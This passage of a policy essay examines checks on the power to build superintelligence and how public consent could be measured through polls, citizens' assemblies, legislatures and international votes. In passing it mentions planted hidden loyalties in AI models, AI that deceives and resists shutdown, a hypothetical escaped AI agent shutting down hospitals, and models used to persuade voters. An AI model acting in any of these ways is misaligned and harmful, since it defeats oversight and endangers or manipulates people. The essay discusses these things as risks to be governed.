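Some signs of whether these limits work would be visible inside the institutions that control AI. If a committee has approved every request for three years, its members may not be reading them. It would be much more reassuring if the committee had refused some requests and no one had been dismissed for it. Inspectors could publish how many hidden loyalties they found in drills where these had been deliberately planted in AI models. Legislators could check whether they received new models on the same day as the president.

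Obedience to courts is a more familiar test. The government obeyed Lin's preliminary order against its measures for more than five months before her final ruling, while still defending those measures. This is only a modestly good sign, because the department's separate exclusion of Anthropic remained in force after the appeals court refused in April to suspend it. Lifting that exclusion after losing in the full court would be better evidence, especially if the department still thought Anthropic was dangerous.

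The best evidence that legal limits work comes from leaders who obey them even when they think obeying will do real harm. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he believed would endanger American troops in Korea. The Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June. He returned the mills that day, and the steelworkers went on strike for seven weeks.

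## Public consent

The *Statement on Superintelligence* treats "strong public buy-in" as a condition of its own, separate from scientific agreement on safety. Courts can check a president's power, but they can't decide whether people want superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which released the statement, had asked 2,000 Americans for their views. Hardin reports that when the statement was released, Aguirre complained that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK".

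### Why safety might not be enough

The argument for requiring consent has four premises:

1. Superintelligence would expose everyone to some risk of death or lasting loss of freedom, and nobody could opt out.
2. People who bear a grave risk should have a say in whether to take it, even if experts judge it small.
3. Nobody can get permission from eight billion individuals, so a fair collective decision has to replace it.
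4. The public has not yet made that decision.

If all four are true, developers should wait until it does.

Medicine offers the most familiar support for the second premise. A surgeon who knows the odds still needs the patient's consent for even a very safe knee operation, because only the patient knows how much the knee matters to them. AI experts are in a similar position because, as Bostrom's calculations showed, how much risk is worth accepting depends on what people value. Given the same estimate of the risk, a 75-year-old with cancer and a parent of two small children might reasonably want different things.

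Pedestrians benefit from roads and can vote for politicians who lower the speed limit, which weakens the critics' objection that drivers also endanger people every day without asking them. The size of the risk also matters. A 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, nearly 70 times the number of people who die on the world's roads each year.

Under the third premise, people have much less say than a patient does, since a majority can overrule everyone else. If 60% of the world's people agreed to superintelligence, more than three billion would face the risk without having agreed, which is a good reason to ask for more than a bare majority.

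Most technologies have spread without any vote, and it was usually safe to wait and see how they turned out. Austria, however, held a referendum on whether to switch on the nuclear power station it had built at Zwentendorf. In November 1978, 50.5% voted against, and the plant has never run.

A stronger objection is that the public knows too little to decide, but voters can say what risks they would accept without knowing how to train a model. Still, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 36% said China was more advanced in AI and only 12% said the United States was, although the leading models are American. Such ignorance is a reason to inform voters before asking them.

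It isn't clear how more information would change their views. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report on the institute's poll, sorts people by their score on a quiz about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. However, the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so worried people were probably more likely to score well. People who work in AI leaned the other way, with 52% supporting unrestricted development. Even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

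The hardest objection is that a country that agrees to superintelligence also commits everyone else to the risk. Americans, who can refuse it only for themselves, make up about 4% of the world's population. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China. When Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered US voters in May, 51% wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49% wanted to act independently.

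### Ways to ask

| Method | Who counts | How informed they are | Does the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample, usually from one country | A few minutes' thought | No |
| Election | Citizens who vote | AI competes with every other issue | It decides who governs, but not what they do |
| Referendum | Citizens who vote | A public campaign, which may mislead them | In some countries |
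| Legislature | Elected members | Hearings, staff and secret briefings | Yes, within the country |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually 50 to 200 people, chosen by lot | Several days of evidence and discussion | Rarely |
| International vote | Governments, often with one vote each | Diplomats follow instructions | Rarely, though the UN Security Council can bind members |

The methods of seeking public consent that inform people best tend to include the fewest people, so it makes sense to combine several. Ireland did this when it reconsidered its constitution's near-total ban on abortion. A citizens' assembly of 99 members and a judge spent five weekends on the subject and recommended changing the ban. Parliament then called a referendum, and 66% of voters approved the change in May 2018.

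Assemblies on AI have considered narrower questions than whether anyone should build superintelligence, and no government appears to have put that question to an assembly. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to advise on how the European Union should use and govern AI. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit partner asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The public's rules overlapped with the company's own by about half, and researchers trained an experimental model on the public's version.

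An international vote would include more countries, but it might not represent their people well. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's, though India has more than 100,000 times as many people. In the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto a decision that restrained them.

### What Americans have told pollsters

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the best-known finding, that 64% of American adults want to hold back superintelligence and only 5% support the status quo. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64% into 30% who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.

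The 5% figure is less fair because it covers only people who wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Roughly another 11% were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes, which is close to what happens now, since American companies need no permission. Including them makes the ratio 64 to 16, or four to one, instead of about thirteen to one. When Tegmark claims that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", he counts that 11% and everyone who was unsure as not wanting a race.

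Pollsters who don't campaign on superintelligence have mostly asked about AI in general. The closest comparison is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on the speed of development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers the same topic, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers regulation. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes a new survey by Bryson Gillette, the Future of Life Institute's pollster.

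| Poll | Sample and date | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | How to develop superhuman AI | 64% never or only once confirmed safe; 16% normally or as fast as possible |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters, late September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, published 30 September 2026 | What US AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
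| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
| Pew Research Center | Adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Speed of AI's advance | 63% too quick; 19% about right; 2% too slow; 16% not sure |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, 16 June–19 July 2026 | Government regulation of AI | 68% too little; 22% about right; 8% too much |

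Only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to stop AI development, less than half the institute's 64%. But Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", which companies already sell, and let people choose a slowdown instead. Someone could consistently want to slow today's AI and prohibit superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

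Several independent pollsters have found that Americans want AI to slow down, so the evidence for this is very strong. The evidence that most want superintelligence prohibited is weaker, because it comes mainly from groups that favour strict limits. A 2023 survey for one such group, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, found that 63% of respondents favoured regulation to prevent superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

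### How wording changes the answers

AP-NORC and Pew found almost the same share of people saying AI was moving too fast. But Pew, which recorded "not sure" as an answer, found a smaller share who thought the pace was about right. Some people who seem satisfied with the pace may have no opinion.

Campaigners can get more agreement in a poll by mentioning dangers first. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76% of adults agreed that companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. The previous question was whether AI could be dangerous, "for instance" by developing nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. Many respondents would probably have agreed anyway, but anyone who answered in that order had just read about these dangers.

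Forced choices cause a different problem. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticises a survey that made people choose between helping American workers and giving incentives to technology companies. Most people will choose the workers, including those who think new technology would help them. But mentioning a rival country doesn't necessarily make people less cautious. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep America ahead of countries like China.

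People may also change their minds when a question becomes concrete, so a poll about superintelligence in general can't settle whether the public would accept a specific project. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), respondents were sceptical of military AI in the abstract, but a plurality supported it after reading that it had helped the US military identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran. Likewise, someone who opposes "superintelligence" might support a particular system that had just designed a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

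### Whom people would trust to decide

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But according to Pew data reported by The Next Web (2026), more Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (67%) than in companies to develop it responsibly (59%).

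These views also depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a reversal between the parties that probably owes more to Trump's return to office than to anything regulators did. Trust is also a poor guide to trustworthiness. In its 25-country survey, Pew found that 89% of Indians and 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI, but that gap doesn't measure how much better India's regulators are.

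Distrust makes it harder to satisfy the 34% who would accept superhuman AI once someone had confirmed its safety, because they would have to believe whoever confirmed it. Bryson Gillette's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to make decisions about advanced AI, but one in five trusted nobody for guidance on its safety.

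### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but the result is weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. A voter who wants cheaper electricity might not object to superintelligence being built in another state.

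Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups supporting safety rules did well. (The Future of Life Institute donates to Transformer's publisher.) Candidates can apparently support AI rules and survive the industry's opposition, although some of the winners might have won anyway in such a good year for Democrats. Shortly before the election, about four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, so the result wasn't an endorsement of the Democrats' AI policy.

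### A test for "strong public buy-in"

The statement doesn't define strong public buy-in, but a government could use a test like this:

1. Two independent polls, six months apart, ask about a specific project, including who would run it and how risky an independent panel thinks it is. At least 60% of adults say yes each time, with "not sure" counting as no.
2. A citizens' assembly of 200 people hears from supporters and opponents over several weekends, and at least two-thirds approve.
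3. The national legislature votes to allow the project.
4. Governments representing two-thirds of the world's population agree, after similar steps at home.

The 60% threshold is demanding but possible. In the institute's 2025 poll, 34% wanted confirmation of safety, 16% already accepted development, and another 16% were people the pollster called "ambiguous". If the first group eventually got that confirmation and everyone in all three groups said yes, support would reach 66%. A 70% threshold would therefore amount to a permanent ban unless some of the people who answered "never" changed their minds. A poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two points, so it should show at least 62% support to confirm that the 60% threshold has been met.

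Repeating the poll matters because individuals' answers are less stable than the totals. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The share expecting AI to harm the country barely moved, from 42% to 39%, but the correlation between people's first and second answers about its impact was only 0.64. (A correlation of 1 would mean that their answers lined up perfectly.)

Developers would also try to influence the result. Mowshowitz recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people wouldn't let OpenAI build it. Advertising is a normal part of politics, but a company could also have its most persuasive model talk to millions of voters individually. The test should forbid that, because agreement produced by a superhuman persuader is poor evidence of consent.

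The fourth step has the most serious flaw. China and India together have about 35% of the world's people, so they could jointly block a project. But the Chinese government could also vote yes on behalf of 1.4 billion people who can't safely disagree with it in public. Excluding those people would be no fairer, and no voting rule solves this problem.

### If support collapses after an accident

Suppose a project passes the test with 64% support. Eight months later, one of its AI agents escapes and shuts down hospitals in three countries, and support falls to 35%.

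If the first vote were final, the project could continue even though people had agreed to it before they knew about this danger. But stopping the project after every bad poll could let one frightening week end years of work. Germany's experience with nuclear power shows the risk of acting on public opinion right after a disaster. The government extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010, then reversed that decision within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident. By the time the last three reactors closed in April 2023, polls found that most Germans opposed closing them.

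A better rule would stop the project for 90 days after any serious accident. Investigators would publish what went wrong, the assembly would meet again, and pollsters would repeat the original question at the end. If support was still below 50%, permission would lapse and the project would have to pass the whole test again. Requiring less support to continue than to start would keep small changes in opinion from repeatedly halting the work. People in the three countries with damaged hospitals should have a say too, so the international vote would also have to be repeated if any of their governments asked.

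The rule works only while people can still stop the project, so the final vote would have to come before they lost that power. The ballot should state that voters might not get another chance to stop the project.
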